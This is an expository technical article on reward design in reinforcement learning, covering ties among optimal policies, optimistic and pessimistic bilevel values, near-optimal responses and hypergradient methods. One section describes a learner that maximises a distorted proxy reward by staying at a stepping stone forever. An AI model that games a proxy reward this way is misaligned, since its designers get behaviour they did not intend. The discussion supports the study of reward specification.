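# When many policies maximise a designed reward: which one training delivers, and what the designer can guarantee

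## Reward design and why many policies can share the maximum

Reward design is the problem of choosing a reward function so that an algorithm that maximises it behaves as its designer wants. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an algorithm (the learner) tries different actions, collects numerical rewards and shifts towards whatever earned more. The designer writes the reward function and must accept whatever behaviour the learner finds.

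Reward design nests one optimisation problem inside another. The learner tries to earn as much of the designed reward as possible. The designer tries to choose a reward for which the learner's solution scores well on the designer's own objective, which may differ from that reward. Game theorists call the designer the leader and the learner the follower. Sometimes the reward and the objective differ because nobody can write the objective down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, with a reward that depends on how many outages occur and how the code performs in regular simulations. The utility company presumably cares about much more than that. In other cases the designer knows exactly what to avoid. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem,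 Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer who wants to keep the learner from taking certain actions in certain states while changing an existing reward as little as possible.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, put the whole arrangement in one line, and count contract design and the training of language models on human feedback among its uses. Let $x$ stand for the designer's choice of reward and $\Pi^*(x)$ for the set of policies (rules of behaviour) that maximise it. The designer then optimises

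$$f\big(x,\ g(\Pi^*(x))\big),$$

where $f$ scores the result for the designer and $g$ picks one policy out of the set. It is easy to read past the $g$. If the set holds a single policy, $g$ has nothing to do. If it holds many, the designer's payoff depends on $g$, which in practice is a fact about the learning algorithm and appears nowhere in the reward.

### States, policies and return

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has finite sets of states and actions, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, and a probability $P(s,a,s')$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The designed reward assigns a number $r(s,a)$ to each action in each state.

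A policy $\pi$ gives, for every state, a probability for each action; a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. Policies may also depend on the whole history so far, but Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that none of these beats the best deterministic policy of the simple kind. The learner's score is the expected discounted return,

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

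with a discount factor $\gamma$ of at least 0 and below 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The maximiser set is the set of all policies that reach the highest possible value of $R$. Grand-Clément warns against speaking of "the" optimal policy, since there may be several.

### The maximisers form a face of a polytope

To see what a maximiser set looks like it helps to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of $\pi$ is

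$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

the expected discounted number of times the policy visits $s$ and takes $a$ there. Swapping the sum and the expectation in the definition of return gives

$$R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The return is the sum of the rewards from each visit. For a fixed reward, it is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, but nonlinear in the action probabilities, because these multiply along a path.

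Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The time spent in a state has to equal the flow into it:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

These are finitely many linear conditions, and the entries always sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a bounded solid with flat sides. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the same correspondence for long-run averages instead of discounted sums, under a condition on how the states connect.

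The points that maximise a linear function over a polytope form a face, which may be a single corner, an edge or something larger. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) gives the usual definition: if $w^\top x \le c_0$ holds everywhere on the polytope, the points where $w^\top x = c_0$ make up a face. Here $w$ is the reward and $c_0$ the highest return. If two occupancy measures both have the highest return, so does any weighted average of them, because return is linear in occupancy. There is therefore either one maximising occupancy measure or a continuum of them.

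Averaging two optimal policies state by state, however, can produce a policy that is not optimal. Grand-Clément gives an example with five states in which the learner starts at $s_0$ and wants to reach a good end state $G$ and avoid a bad one, $B$. Policy 1 plays action 1 everywhere and travels $s_0 \to s_1 \to G$. Policy 2 plays action 2 everywhere and travels $s_0 \to s_2 \to G$. Both are optimal, but action 2 at $s_1$ leads to $B$, as does action 1 at $s_2$. A learner that averages the two policies state by state, tossing a fresh coin at each step, ends in $B$ half the time. A learner that tosses one coin at the start and follows the chosen policy throughout always reaches $G$, and this procedure averages the occupancy measures. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* includes a lemma that every convex combination of optimal deterministic policies is optimal. This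 is true for occupancy measures, and for policies that are optimal from every starting state, but Grand-Clément's example shows that it does not hold in general for state-by-state averages.

### Where ties come from

Policies can tie in return for several different reasons. The reason matters to a designer because the slightest change to the reward values breaks some ties, while others survive any change the designer can make.

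The most familiar example is a choice of routes. A reward for arrival is the same for any two routes of equal length, whatever lies along them. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes it as common knowledge that one objective can have several optimal policies, typically "genuinely different strategies that visit different states".

A tie can also be a numerical coincidence. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the learner chooses between two actions, one of which leads to a rewarding state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. At $p = 1/2$, either action or any mixture of the two gives the same return, but the tie disappears if $p$ changes to $0.51$.

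Ties also arise from states that a maximising policy never visits, because its choice of action there does not affect its return. In the five-state process, Policy 1 would take a disastrous action at $s_2$ but is still optimal because it never reaches that state. Banihashem and colleagues allow for this in their definition of acceptable behaviour, which requires admissible actions only in states with non-zero occupancy. The definition is sensible as long as the learner stays on its path. If someone later starts it at $s_2$, its action there makes the difference between $G$ and $B$. Grand-Clément reserves the term "uniformly optimal" for policies that are optimal from every starting distribution. Classical planning algorithms, which know the whole process, mostly return uniformly optimal policies, but a learner that works only from its own experience has no data from states it does not visit.

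Pass/fail rewards let many policies tie for the maximum. A language model that answers mathematics problems, for example, may get 1 for an answer that a checker accepts and 0 for any other. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses a toy case with five possible answers, three of them acceptable. A model that always gives the first acceptable answer has expected reward 1, and so does a model that divides its probability among all three in any proportions. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) note in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that once all the probability is on accepted answers, the objective provides no gradient favouring one such policy over another.

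Finally, two goals may coincide on every training case. If every training maze has its exit at the right-hand edge, heading for the exit and heading right earn the same reward. Formally, this is the case of unvisited states again, because the starting distribution gives zero probability to mazes with exits elsewhere.

Ties caused by numerical coincidence would be rare if the reward were picked at random, but designers optimise, and optimisation tends to push the reward onto the boundary where the learner's choice flips. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example from game theory, in which the leader commits to a probability $p$ instead of a reward. For $p$ below 1/2, the follower prefers the response that gives the leader $3 + p$; above 1/2, the follower switches and the leader gets $1 + p$. The leader wants $p$ as high as possible without causing the switch, and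 so ends up at $p = 1/2$, where the follower is indifferent. The leader gets 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. Otherwise the leader gets 1.5, which is less than the 2 available in the ordinary simultaneous game, without commitment.

### A grid with twenty best routes

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) treats how a learner breaks ties between optimal policies as one of the things a designer may get wrong about the learner. In a 4 by 4 grid world, for example, the designer may care which route the learner takes to the final cell but be able to put reward only on that cell. The designer may then have no way to remove the tie between routes, and the same reward can give the designer a payoff of 1 or 0, depending on which route the learner takes.

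Suppose that the learner starts in the top-left cell of a 4 × 4 grid and that the final cell is at the bottom right. Each move always takes the learner one cell up, down, left or right. The run ends on arrival, and only the last move earns a reward, $R > 0$. A route of $n$ moves then has a return of $\gamma^{n-1}R$, so shorter routes have higher returns when $0 < \gamma < 1$. The shortest routes need six moves, three to the right and three down, in any order. There are $6!/(3!\,3!) = 20$ such routes, each with a return of $\gamma^5 R$, so all twenty are maximisers, as is every mixture of them.

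Now suppose the designer gets 1 if the route passes through the cell in row 2, column 3, and 0 otherwise. There are three ways to reach that cell in three moves and three ways to continue from it, so nine routes give the designer 1 and the other eleven give 0.

The designer can change only $R$. Doubling it doubles every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policies maximise it, and neither does adding a constant everywhere in an endless process. If $R = 0$, every policy ties, including those that wander forever. If $R$ is negative, the learner does best by never arriving. No value of $R$ separates the nine routes from the eleven. Even if training succeeds completely, in the sense that the learner attains $\gamma^5 R$, the designer's expected payoff may be anything from 0 to 1.

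Assuming that the learner chooses "at random" does not help much, because there is more than one way to choose at random and still maximise the reward. A learner that picks each of the twenty routes with equal probability passes through the marked cell 45% of the time (9/20). A learner that tosses a fair coin between right and down wherever both are open passes through it 37.5% of the time (3/8).

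### Near-ties, and why finite training makes them matter

Two policies are in an exact tie if their returns are equal, and in a near-tie if their returns differ by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. A policy is $\epsilon$-optimal if its return is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum. In the polytope, the $\epsilon$-optimal policies form a thin slice that contains the optimal face and may also include corners outside that face.

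In the grid with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, a six-move route returns about 0.951 and an eight-move route about 0.932. A learner that stops within 0.02 of the maximum may therefore settle on an eight-move route instead of one of the twenty shortest. Every eight-move route includes a step up or to the left, and no shortest route does. Unlike with exact ties, the scale of the reward matters here. With $R = 10$, the gap is ten times wider, and the same tolerance excludes the eight-move routes.

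An exactly optimal policy can be computed when the process is small and fully known. Policy iteration improves a policy step by step until nothing changes, and the result is exactly optimal. Value iteration repeatedly updates an estimate of what each state is worth, and it usually has to be stopped while those estimates are still approximate. Grand-Clément shows that if the estimates are within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the resulting policy's return is within $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is $198\epsilon$, so estimates within 0.01 of the truth guarantee only that the policy's return is within 1.98 of the best.

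A learner that has to discover the process by sampling is worse off, because no finite number of samples can guarantee it an exactly optimal policy. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small process on which any method that promises an $\epsilon$-optimal policy with probability $1-\delta$ needs, on average, at least $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{2.4\delta}$ samples. For 95% confidence, that is about 212 samples at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 2,120 at $\epsilon = 0.001$. These numbers are tiny by modern standards, but the bound grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. A designer can reasonably count only on getting a policy somewhere in the slice.

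Some papers take this as their starting point. In Banihashem and colleagues' model, the learner may pick any deterministic policy within a strictly positive $\epsilon$ of the maximum, and the designer has to prepare for the worst of them. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) does something similar for games, and notes that the set of responses the leader has to allow for grows with the tolerance. In the example of the leader choosing a commitment probability, moving from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.49$ breaks the exact tie and lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.01. But the follower's preference is then slight, and if the follower fails to act on it, the leader gets 1.49 instead of 3.49.

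### When every maximiser is bad

Ties are a different problem from a reward that is simply wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a clear example of a wrong reward. Their example has a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount $M$. The learner must pass through the stepping stone to reach the goal, and then returns to the common state, where it stays for a long time. The designed reward gives the stepping stone a modest positive value, such as $M/20$, because people rightly see it as a sign of progress. If the waits in the common state are long enough, the learner earns the most designed reward by staying at the stepping stone forever. Its true average reward is then −1, the lowest possible. Their theorem applies to every policy that maximises the designed reward when $M$ is large enough and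 the waits are long enough, so it makes no difference how the learner breaks ties.

Their picture uses the same geometry, with long-run averages in place of discounted sums. The achievable behaviours form a triangle. The true reward points towards the corner where the learner keeps returning to the goal, and the distorted reward points towards the corner where it stays put. Between those two directions, one is at right angles to the edge joining the corners, and a reward in that direction makes every behaviour on the edge optimal. If the reward turns past this tie towards the distorted reward, the optimal behaviour changes from the intended one, returning to the goal, to staying put.

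This suggests asking early on, when judging a reward, whether at least one maximiser is acceptable. If none is, the designer needs a different reward or, as Marklund and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper, a learner that stops well short of the maximum. If only some are, the reward may be usable, and the next question is what selects among the maximisers.

### Two additions that select a maximiser

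Two standard additions to the objective select among policies that earn the same reward. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{a(y)}$, which measures how far a distribution $q$ lies from a reference $a$. It is zero when they agree and large when $q$ puts weight where $a$ has little. In Dymetman's five-answer example, the reference model gives the three acceptable answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The policy that keeps those proportions and drops the other two answers has a divergence of 0.69, while the policy that always gives the first answer has a divergence of 2.30. Both earn a reward of 1, so a small penalty on divergence favours the one that keeps the proportions.

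Entropy regularisation rewards the learner for choosing actions more randomly, by adding $\tau$ times the entropy $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$ to the reward in each state it visits. Zeng and colleagues note that the maximiser is unique for any $\tau > 0$, provided the starting distribution covers every state. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives existence and uniqueness as the main technical reason for assuming entropy regularisation.

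A unique maximiser is easier to predict, but the designer may still dislike it. In the 4 by 4 grid, an entropy bonus leads the learner to spread its choices over all twenty shortest routes, including the eleven that are worth nothing to the designer.

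## Scoring a reward by its best and its worst maximiser

A designer who does not know which maximiser the learner will return can still work out the best and the worst that could happen. As before, let $\Pi^*(x)$ be the set of policies that maximise the designed reward $x$, and let $f(x,\pi)$ be the designer's payoff if the learner returns the policy $\pi$. The optimistic value of the reward is the payoff from the maximiser that suits the designer best, and the pessimistic value is the payoff from the one that suits the designer worst:

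$$\mathrm{Opti}(x)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi^*(x)} f(x,\pi),\qquad \mathrm{Pess}(x)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi^*(x)} f(x,\pi).$$

If training reaches the maximum, the actual payoff lies between the pessimistic and optimistic values, whatever the selection rule. In the grid with twenty best routes, every positive reward on the final cell has an optimistic value of 1 and a pessimistic value of 0. If the designer wanted only a high designed reward, all maximisers would be equally good and the two values would be equal, so a gap between them means that the designer cares about something the reward leaves out.

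For a small, fully known process, both values are easy to compute, at least when the designer's payoff is a sum over visits, as the return is. The first step is to find the highest return, $R^*$, over the polytope of occupancy measures. The second is to find the designer's highest and lowest payoffs over the part of the polytope where the return equals $R^*$. Each of these three searches is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

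Choosing a reward is harder than scoring one. An optimistic designer looks for the $x$ with the highest $\mathrm{Opti}(x)$, and a pessimistic designer for the $x$ with the highest $\mathrm{Pess}(x)$. Mathematicians study both problems as bilevel optimisation, usually minimising costs instead of maximising payoffs. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) puts "min" in quotation marks when it states the general problem, because the problem doesn't specify how the follower breaks ties.

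"Pessimism" has a different meaning in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. There it means lowering the estimates for actions that the records cover poorly, to account for the learner's uncertainty about the environment. The pessimistic value instead accounts for the designer's uncertainty about the learner, so it can be low even if the learner knows the environment perfectly.

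### A bonus that is only just large enough

Wu and colleagues give an example in which the two values are as far apart as they can be. The learner starts at cell (1,2) of a 4 by 4 grid with obstacles. Reaching the goal at (4,1) gives it a reward of 3, and reaching the goal at (4,3) gives it 2. The run ends after four steps, just enough to reach one goal, and rewards are not discounted. With a budget of 1, the designer may place a bonus $x$ on cell (3,3), which is on the way to the goal at (4,3). The designer gets 1 if the learner reaches the bonus cell and 0 otherwise. These payoffs come from computer security, where a defender plants fake machines in a network and gains when an attacker targets one.

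The learner's only choice is between two routes. The target route, through the bonus cell, gives a reward of $2+x$, where $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the other route gives 3.

| Bonus | Maximisers | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 \le x < 1$ | the other route | 0 | 0 |
| $x = 1$ | both routes and every mixture of them | 1 | 0 |

The best optimistic value is 1, which only the full bonus achieves. The best pessimistic value is 0, which every permitted bonus achieves, including no bonus. A bonus above 1 would make the target route strictly better, but the budget doesn't allow one. So an optimistic designer uses the whole budget, while a pessimistic designer has no reason to use any of it. The two designers agree about the grid, the learner's goals and what the budget allows, and differ only in what they assume the learner does when it is indifferent.

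### Strong and weak equilibria, and the convention in contracts

Game theorists call the outcome a strong Stackelberg equilibrium when the leader chooses optimally, assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one when the leader assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader. In the two-route example, the full bonus and the target route form a strong equilibrium, while any permitted bonus and the other route form a weak one. *A Review on Bilevel Optimization* (Sinha, Malo and Deb, 2017) swaps the labels, calling the optimistic position "weak" and the pessimistic one "strong".

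*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* describes the strong version as the standard solution concept for such games. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how a principal should pay an agent with different interests, also assumes by convention that an agent who is indifferent between two actions takes the one the principal prefers. The usual defence is that the principal could pay a cent more to make the agent strictly prefer that action, so the convention gets the cost wrong by only a cent.

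That defence works, but only if someone can pay the extra cent and the payment can depend on whatever distinguishes the two actions. In Wu and colleagues' example, the budget prevents the extra payment. In the grid with twenty best routes, the payment cannot depend on the route, since every route collects the same reward on the final cell.

Another defence of the optimistic value appeals to goodwill. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts that a single indifferent follower might reasonably do the leader a favour. This is less plausible with several followers, because different equilibria may give them different payoffs, and they may all prefer another equilibrium to the one that is best for the leader. The paper therefore has its leader plan for the worst equilibrium. A training algorithm has no goodwill towards its designer even when there is only one learner, so the optimistic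 value needs other support, such as evidence about which maximisers the algorithm tends to find.

Economists also study stricter requirements than the usual convention. Full implementation requires every equilibrium of a scheme to be acceptable, and unique implementation requires that there be only one. With several agents, meeting either requirement can be expensive even when nobody is indifferent. Suppose that two workers can each work, at a personal cost of 1, or shirk. Their project succeeds for certain if both work, with probability 0.4 if one does, and with probability 0.2 if neither does. Each worker gets a bonus $b$ if it succeeds. If the other works, a worker's expected payoff is $b-1$ from working and $0.4b$ from shirking, so working is better if $b$ exceeds 5/3. If the other shirks, the expected payoffs are $0.4b-1$ and $0.2b$, so working is better only if $b$ exceeds 5.

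With a bonus of 2 each, both working is an equilibrium, but so is both shirking. The cheapest way to make both working the only equilibrium is to pay one worker slightly more than 5, enough that they work whatever the other does, and the other slightly more than 5/3, for a total of about 6.67. If the principal only needs the good equilibrium to exist, and trusts the workers to play it, a total of about 3.33 is enough, half as much.

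### Why the best worst case may be out of reach

A pessimistic designer can run into a more technical problem, which is that no reward may be the best one. Change the two-route example so that there is no budget, but the designer values the target route at 2 and pays the bonus personally. If the learner takes the target route, the designer gets $2-x$, and otherwise 0. The pessimistic value is then

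$$\mathrm{Pess}(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x\le 1,\\ 2-x & \text{if } x>1.\end{cases}$$

A bonus of 1.1 guarantees the designer 0.9, a bonus of 1.01 guarantees 0.99, and so on towards 1. But at exactly $x=1$ the tie returns and the guarantee falls to 0. Any bonus above 1 can be improved by lowering it slightly while keeping it above 1, so no bonus is best. The optimistic problem does have a best bonus, $x=1$, which gives an optimistic value of exactly 1.

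The missing optimum does little harm here. A designer who settles for 0.99 loses almost nothing, whereas under the budget of 1 the designer loses the whole payoff in the worst case. The limiting payoff of 1 is also a possible outcome, reached when a bonus of 1 is followed by the target route. *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026) proves that, in games with one leader and several followers, some pair of a decision and an optimal response always attains the limiting value. However, the followers might respond to that decision in a different way that is worse for the leader.

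Salas (2024), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, states that a best decision exists for an optimistic leader if the permitted decisions form a closed and bounded set, both payoffs are continuous, and the follower chooses from a fixed closed and bounded set. Reward design in a finite process satisfies the last condition because changing the reward does not change which occupancy measures are possible.

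The standard theorem for a pessimistic leader adds a condition called lower semicontinuity of the maximiser set. It requires that, for any sequence of rewards approaching a reward $x$, every maximiser at $x$ be the limit of maximisers at those rewards. The example violates this condition because the other route is a maximiser at $x=1$, but the target route is the only maximiser for any bonus slightly above 1.

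This condition, lower semicontinuity, is very demanding for a finite Markov decision process. The maximisers form a face of the polytope, and a small enough change in the reward can remove corners from that face but cannot add new ones. The condition rules out removing them. So if it holds at every reward in a connected range, the maximisers are the same throughout that range, and the designer cannot influence the learner by choosing among those rewards. The theorem therefore guarantees a best reward mostly in cases where the choice of reward does not affect the learner.

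The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a budget of 1 it fails at $x=1$, yet a pessimistic optimum exists because every bonus is worth 0. Whether a pessimistic optimum exists can also depend on the leader's permitted range. Stein and Zemkoho's *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* gives an example in which the leader picks a number between $\xi$ and 1. A pessimistic optimum exists if $\xi$ is −1 or lower, but not if $\xi$ lies strictly between −1 and 0.

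Salas also proves that a pessimistic optimum always exists for a class of linear problems in which the leader's decision shifts the follower's constraints but does not change the follower's linear objective. The result does not apply to reward design, where the designer changes the objective and the constraints stay fixed.

### Three problems, one inside another

An optimistic designer can choose the learner's policy along with the reward, provided the policy maximises that reward. This gives two levels, the designer's problem and the learner's problem inside it. A pessimistic designer cannot choose the policy and must instead find the worst maximiser of each reward before comparing that reward with others, which adds a third level. Pujara and Sinha therefore call pessimistic bilevel optimisation a three-level task. They write that it has no straightforward conversion into a single-level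 problem, unlike the optimistic version, which often does.

Recent work has tried to reduce the computation needed to handle the three levels. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) and *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) both propose methods that adjust all the variables a little at each step, instead of solving the inner problems again whenever the outer decision changes. An older approach, which Stein and Zemkoho trace to Molodtsov, gives the follower a slight incentive to harm the leader and lets it fall short of its best response by a small tolerance. This produces an optimistic problem whose value approaches the pessimistic value if the incentive and the tolerance both shrink to zero and the tolerance shrinks faster.

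Smoothing can lead a search to a reward with a poor worst case. In the two-route example, the pessimistic value jumps from almost 1 to 0 as the bonus falls to 1, and an approximation that rounds off this jump can lead the search right to it. Stein and Zemkoho warn that methods of this kind may well return points that are at best optimistic optima, not pessimistic ones. In the example, that point would be $x=1$, where the worst-case payoff is 0. It is therefore worth recomputing the exact pessimistic value of any reward such a method returns.

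Stein and Zemkoho's own method removes the inner levels by duality, a standard way to turn a minimisation into a maximisation with the same value. For a finite process in which the designer's payoff is a sum over visits, the first step is to replace the condition that the learner attains the maximum by a charge $w$ on every unit of return that a policy falls short:

$$\mathrm{Pess}(x)=\max_{w\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \Big[f(x,\pi)+w\,\big(R^*_x-R_x(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

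Here $R_x(\pi)$ is the return of $\pi$ under the reward $x$, $R^*_x$ is the highest return, and the minimum runs over all policies. If the penalty is large enough, a policy that does not maximise the reward cannot be the worst case, so the minimum depends only on the maximisers. A second use of duality turns the remaining minimum into a maximum, so the designer can optimise everything in a single problem.

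If the designer personally pays a bonus of $1+t$, with $t>0$, the target route gives the designer $1-t$ and has no shortfall. The other route gives 0 and falls short by $t$. The expression in brackets is therefore at least the smaller of $1-t$ and $wt$, and some policy attains that value. For a given charge $w$, the designer does best by setting $t=1/(1+w)$, which makes the two equal and gives $w/(1+w)$. A charge of 99 corresponds to a bonus of 1.01 and a payoff of 0.99. Reaching 1 would require an infinite charge, so the reformulated problem has no optimum either. Stein and Zemkoho note that their method inherits this defect in general.

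They conclude, contrary to the reviews, that pessimistic problems need not be inherently harder than optimistic ones. Their method depends on convexity assumptions, which linear problems and reward design in a finite process both satisfy, and it did better than existing methods in their preliminary experiments. In the linear case, however, it produces a nonconvex quadratic problem, in which a search can get stuck at a local optimum.

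Reformulating the problem cannot remove every computational limit. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find even an approximately minimum-cost change to a reward that makes every near-optimal deterministic policy admissible. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of the minimum that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* shows that in finite games the strong equilibrium is easy to compute, but the version that protects the leader against near-optimal responses is NP-hard to approximate closely. An approximation scheme does exist for that version, with a running time only somewhat worse than polynomial. Someone who only has to judge a given reward avoids most of these difficulties, because the two linear programs are enough.

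### Checking near-ties as well as ties

The pessimistic value covers exact maximisers only, and finite training guarantees at best a policy close to the maximum. A more useful check minimises the designer's payoff over every policy within $\epsilon$ of the best return:

$$\mathrm{Pess}_\epsilon(x)=\min\{f(x,\pi)\,:\,R_x(\pi)\ge R^*_x-\epsilon\}.$$

In a small known process this is again a linear program. Increasing $\epsilon$ admits more policies, so the result can only fall or stay the same. With a bonus of 1.005 that the designer pays, the target route is the only maximiser and the pessimistic value is 0.995. But the other route gives the learner only 0.005 less reward, so the check at $\epsilon=0.01$ includes it and returns 0.

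The designer's guarantee depends on whether the check includes randomised policies. If the learner can return only deterministic policies, a bonus slightly above 1.01 excludes the other route at $\epsilon=0.01$, and the designer is guaranteed almost 0.99. If the learner can randomise, it can take the other route with probability $q$ and lose only $q(x-1)$ in return, where $x$ is the bonus. It stays within $\epsilon$ of the maximum return as long as $q$ is at most $\epsilon/(x-1)$. The designer's worst-case payoff is then $(2-x)\big(1-\epsilon/(x-1)\big)$ for bonuses of at least $1+\epsilon$. This is highest at $x=1+\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where it equals $(1-\sqrt{\epsilon})^2$. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the best bonus is 1.1 and guarantees only 0.81.

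Banihashem and colleagues consider deterministic policies, and *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* considers followers who pick a single action. Their guarantees might therefore seem too optimistic for a learner that randomises, as language models and many other trained policies do.

Both papers also count a response as near-optimal only if it falls short by strictly less than the tolerance, which restores the missing optimum. For a learner that picks a single route, this strict definition excludes the other route at a bonus of exactly $1+\epsilon$, which is the best bonus. If a shortfall of exactly $\epsilon$ also counted, the bonus would have to exceed $1+\epsilon$, and there would again be no smallest sufficient bonus. Banihashem and colleagues prove that an optimal reward always exists under the strict definition, provided at least one policy is admissible. The strictness matters less with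 randomised policies, because the set of near-optimal policies then changes gradually with the reward.

The result of the check as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero depends on whether the designer may adjust the reward as $\epsilon$ changes. For a fixed reward in a finite process, the check converges to the pessimistic value. If the result stays low however small $\epsilon$ gets, the reward has a harmful exact tie that longer training cannot remove. If the result rises, the harm comes from near-ties, and training closer to the maximum will help.

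If the designer instead picks the best reward for each $\epsilon$, the limit can be much higher. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* proves that the leader's guaranteed payoff then approaches the strong equilibrium payoff as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and that for small $\epsilon$ the difference is at most a constant times $\epsilon$. The theorem requires what the paper calls a positive inducibility gap, meaning that for every response, the leader has a strategy that makes that response better for the follower than any other by at least a fixed positive amount.

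This condition separates the two versions of the bonus example. Without a budget, the designer can make either route strictly better, and the guarantee rises to the optimistic optimum of 1 as $\epsilon$ shrinks. With a budget of 1, the designer can at best make the target route equal to the other, so the inducibility gap is zero and the guarantee stays at 0 for every $\epsilon$. The limit therefore distinguishes ties that the designer can break in the target's favour with a small change to the reward from ties that the designer cannot.

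### Assumptions between the extremes

A designer can also assume something between the best and the worst. Stein and Zemkoho mention models of partial cooperation, which take a weighted average of the two values. Salas describes a more general approach, in which the leader has a belief, a probability distribution over the follower's optimal responses to each decision, and maximises the expected payoff. The optimistic and pessimistic assumptions are the special cases in which the belief puts all the probability on the best or the worst response. A "neutral" leader, who has no information, spreads the probability evenly over all the optimal responses.

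In the two-route example at $x=1$, a neutral designer expects 0.5. A designer who pays the bonus still has no optimal bonus, because the expected payoff is below 1 at a bonus of 1 but approaches 1 as the bonus falls towards 1. "Evenly" is also ambiguous. An even spread over all the maximising occupancy measures can give a different answer from an even choice among routes or a fair coin at each fork, and those last two already gave different answers in the grid with twenty best routes.

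Another model, called quantal response, does not treat exact ties as special. The follower chooses worse responses too, with a probability that falls exponentially as their payoff drops. For two routes this gives

$$\Pr(\text{target route})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1)/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means a more reliable maximiser. The probability is 0.5 at $x=1$ and rises smoothly with the bonus, so the paying designer does have a best choice. At $\tau=0.1$ it is a bonus of about 1.2, with an expected payoff of about 0.70.

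However, the designer has to know $\tau$. If $\tau$ is actually 0.5, the same bonus of 1.2 gives the designer an expected payoff of about 0.48. The main argument for worst-case analysis in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* is that it requires much less knowledge about the follower than a probabilistic model does.

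## Checking what a reward-design algorithm assumes about ties

Many reward-design algorithms tune the reward by gradient ascent. They estimate how the designer's payoff changes with each reward parameter, then take a small step uphill. If the learner responds to the reward $x$ with the policy $\pi^*(x)$, the slope they need is

$$\frac{d}{dx}f\big(x,\pi^*(x)\big)=\nabla_x f+\nabla_\pi f\cdot\frac{\partial \pi^*(x)}{\partial x}.$$

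Researchers call this the hypergradient. The first term is the direct effect of the reward on the designer, such as the cost of a bonus. The second is the indirect effect through the learner's behaviour, and it exists only if $\pi^*(x)$ is a single policy that changes smoothly with $x$.

In the two-route example from the previous section, the learner earns $2+x$ on the target route and 3 on the other. It takes the other route when the bonus $x$ is below 1 and the target route when $x$ is above 1. Below 1, the slope of its behaviour with respect to $x$ is zero, so a gradient method cannot detect that a larger bonus would help. At exactly 1, the slope is undefined. Published algorithms avoid this problem by assuming a unique maximiser, by regularising the learner so that one exists, or by specifying a selection rule and optimising for it.

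### Assuming that the maximiser is unique

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the learner's outputs and a reward model is fitted to their choices. Changing the reward changes the policy, and so changes the outputs that people compare. *PARL* accounts for this dependence by differentiating through the learner's optimum. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J$ for its return, the derivative is

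$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial x}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta x}J.$$

The Hessian $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J$ measures how sharply the return curves around the maximum. Return is flat along a continuum of tied policies, so the Hessian has no inverse there and the formula is undefined.

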